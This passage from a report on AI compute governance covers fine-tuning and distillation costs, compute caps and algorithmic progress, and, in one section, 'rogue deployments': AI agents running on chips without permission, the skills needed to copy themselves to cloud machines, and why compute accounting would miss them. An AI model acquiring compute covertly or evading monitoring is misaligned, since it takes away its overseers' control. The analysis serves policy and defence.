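Such a group has little reason to train a model from scratch, however, because it can start with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 420 H100-hours, which would cost less than $700. The fine-tuned model's capabilities depend mostly on what the original model could already do.

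Distillation is another way to benefit from someone else's compute. The group collects answers from a more capable model and trains its own model to imitate them. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of those answers takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $6,700 of chip time. The group would also have to pay for the answers. If the more capable model were on the scale of Grok 4, training it would have taken more than 80,000 times as much compute. The smaller model would probably be less capable than the one it imitates, but it could be far more capable than its own training compute would suggest.

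A bound on the group's compute can therefore rule out that it trained a new leading model from scratch, but the group might still have a dangerous model. To rule that out, a regulator would also need to know which open-weight models exist, what they can do after fine-tuning, and how well developers prevent customers from copying their closed models.

### An AI system that acquires compute without permission

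An AI system could itself be the actor if it ran on chips without permission. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of AI agents that operate on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

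The system's controllable compute would be whatever it could use before someone stopped it, either on its developer's chips or elsewhere. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes tests of the skills this would take, such as obtaining a model's parameters, signing up for cloud services and setting up copies on other machines. These tests measure whether a system can get compute at all, which can't be inferred from a count of the world's chips.

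A system needs far less compute to keep running than to train a successor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight H100s each could hold the model and leave some memory for running it. Renting both servers would cost about $610 a day. The same 16 chips would take 500 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

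A rogue deployment therefore needs a minimum absolute amount of compute, and that minimum is too low for any estimate of a fleet to rule one out. One ten-thousandth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 174 H100e, enough for ten deployments of this size. Compute accounting with a 5% margin would not detect them. Developers would have to look for unauthorised activity directly, through access logs and network monitoring.

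The relative share matters if the system tries to spread. Defenders could run many more AI systems to search for it, and the system would have to obtain many more chips before it could compete with them or train a better model. Cloud companies would also notice larger amounts of stolen or rented compute more easily.

### Algorithms improve under compute caps too

All these breakout times depend on how quickly algorithms improve. Estimates of the rate are uncertain, and small differences add up over a few years:

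| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10,000 H100e to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 146 days | 73 days |
| Threefold | 97 days | 32 days |
| Fivefold | 58 days | 12 days |

A single rate may not apply to every actor, either. Some innovations behind past progress help thousands of chips work together efficiently, so they are of little use to someone with a hundred chips. An analyst who applies the average rate to a small actor may overestimate how fast it will catch up.

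A cap on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for experiments. Barnett tested this with 36 pretraining innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he read the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would still have been possible under different caps.

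About half of the innovations would have remained possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to hardware as fast as eight H100s. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of experiments, which eight H100s could repeat in three and a half hours at 40% utilisation. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers could test without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware.

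Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

Barnett's estimate of how many innovations a compute cap would block could be too low or too high. He counted only published experiments, and researchers may have used much more compute on failed attempts or on later tests at full scale. He also could not include the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because of these omissions, the study understates how much compute the research used. But researchers with limited compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so a cap might block fewer innovations than he estimated. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and other methods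 that developers use after pretraining.

Caps may have more effect in future. Among the innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, operations per project grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median project in 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be as fast as about 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels could then slow research. The proposed MIRI ban would have a weaker effect than a cap on a whole project, because it limits each run to 10²⁴ FLOP and a project can include many runs. The ban would therefore have to rely more on its separate restrictions on research.

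### What compute still limits

Even if everyone learns of new algorithms at once, the actor with the most chips can use them first and on the largest scale. In 100 days, an actor with the 10,000 H100e in the worked example could complete a run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-fifteenth of the estimate for Grok 4. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take about 2.4 years before a 100-day run on the same chips could match Grok 4, and by then the leading developers would have more capable models.

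The size of a fleet also limits how many AI systems its owner can run, which matters more than the size of one training run if those systems do research or carry out attacks. Dean expected the leading developer of 2027 to use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 35% for experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5–10% for running its AI researchers. A treaty that limited only training runs would leave most of these uses unrestricted.

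If that developer runs a million copies on 6% of its fleet, each copy uses about one H100e. At that rate, a covert project with 10,000 H100e of similarly suitable chips could run about 10,000 copies of the same model, one-hundredth as many, but that would leave no compute for experiments or further training.

How much protection this gives depends on the threat. Against a cyberattack, two years' warning and a hundred times as many AI systems could let defenders find and fix most of the weaknesses first. If one capable model in the wrong hands could cause a catastrophe that nobody could defend against, a cap on compute would only delay it.
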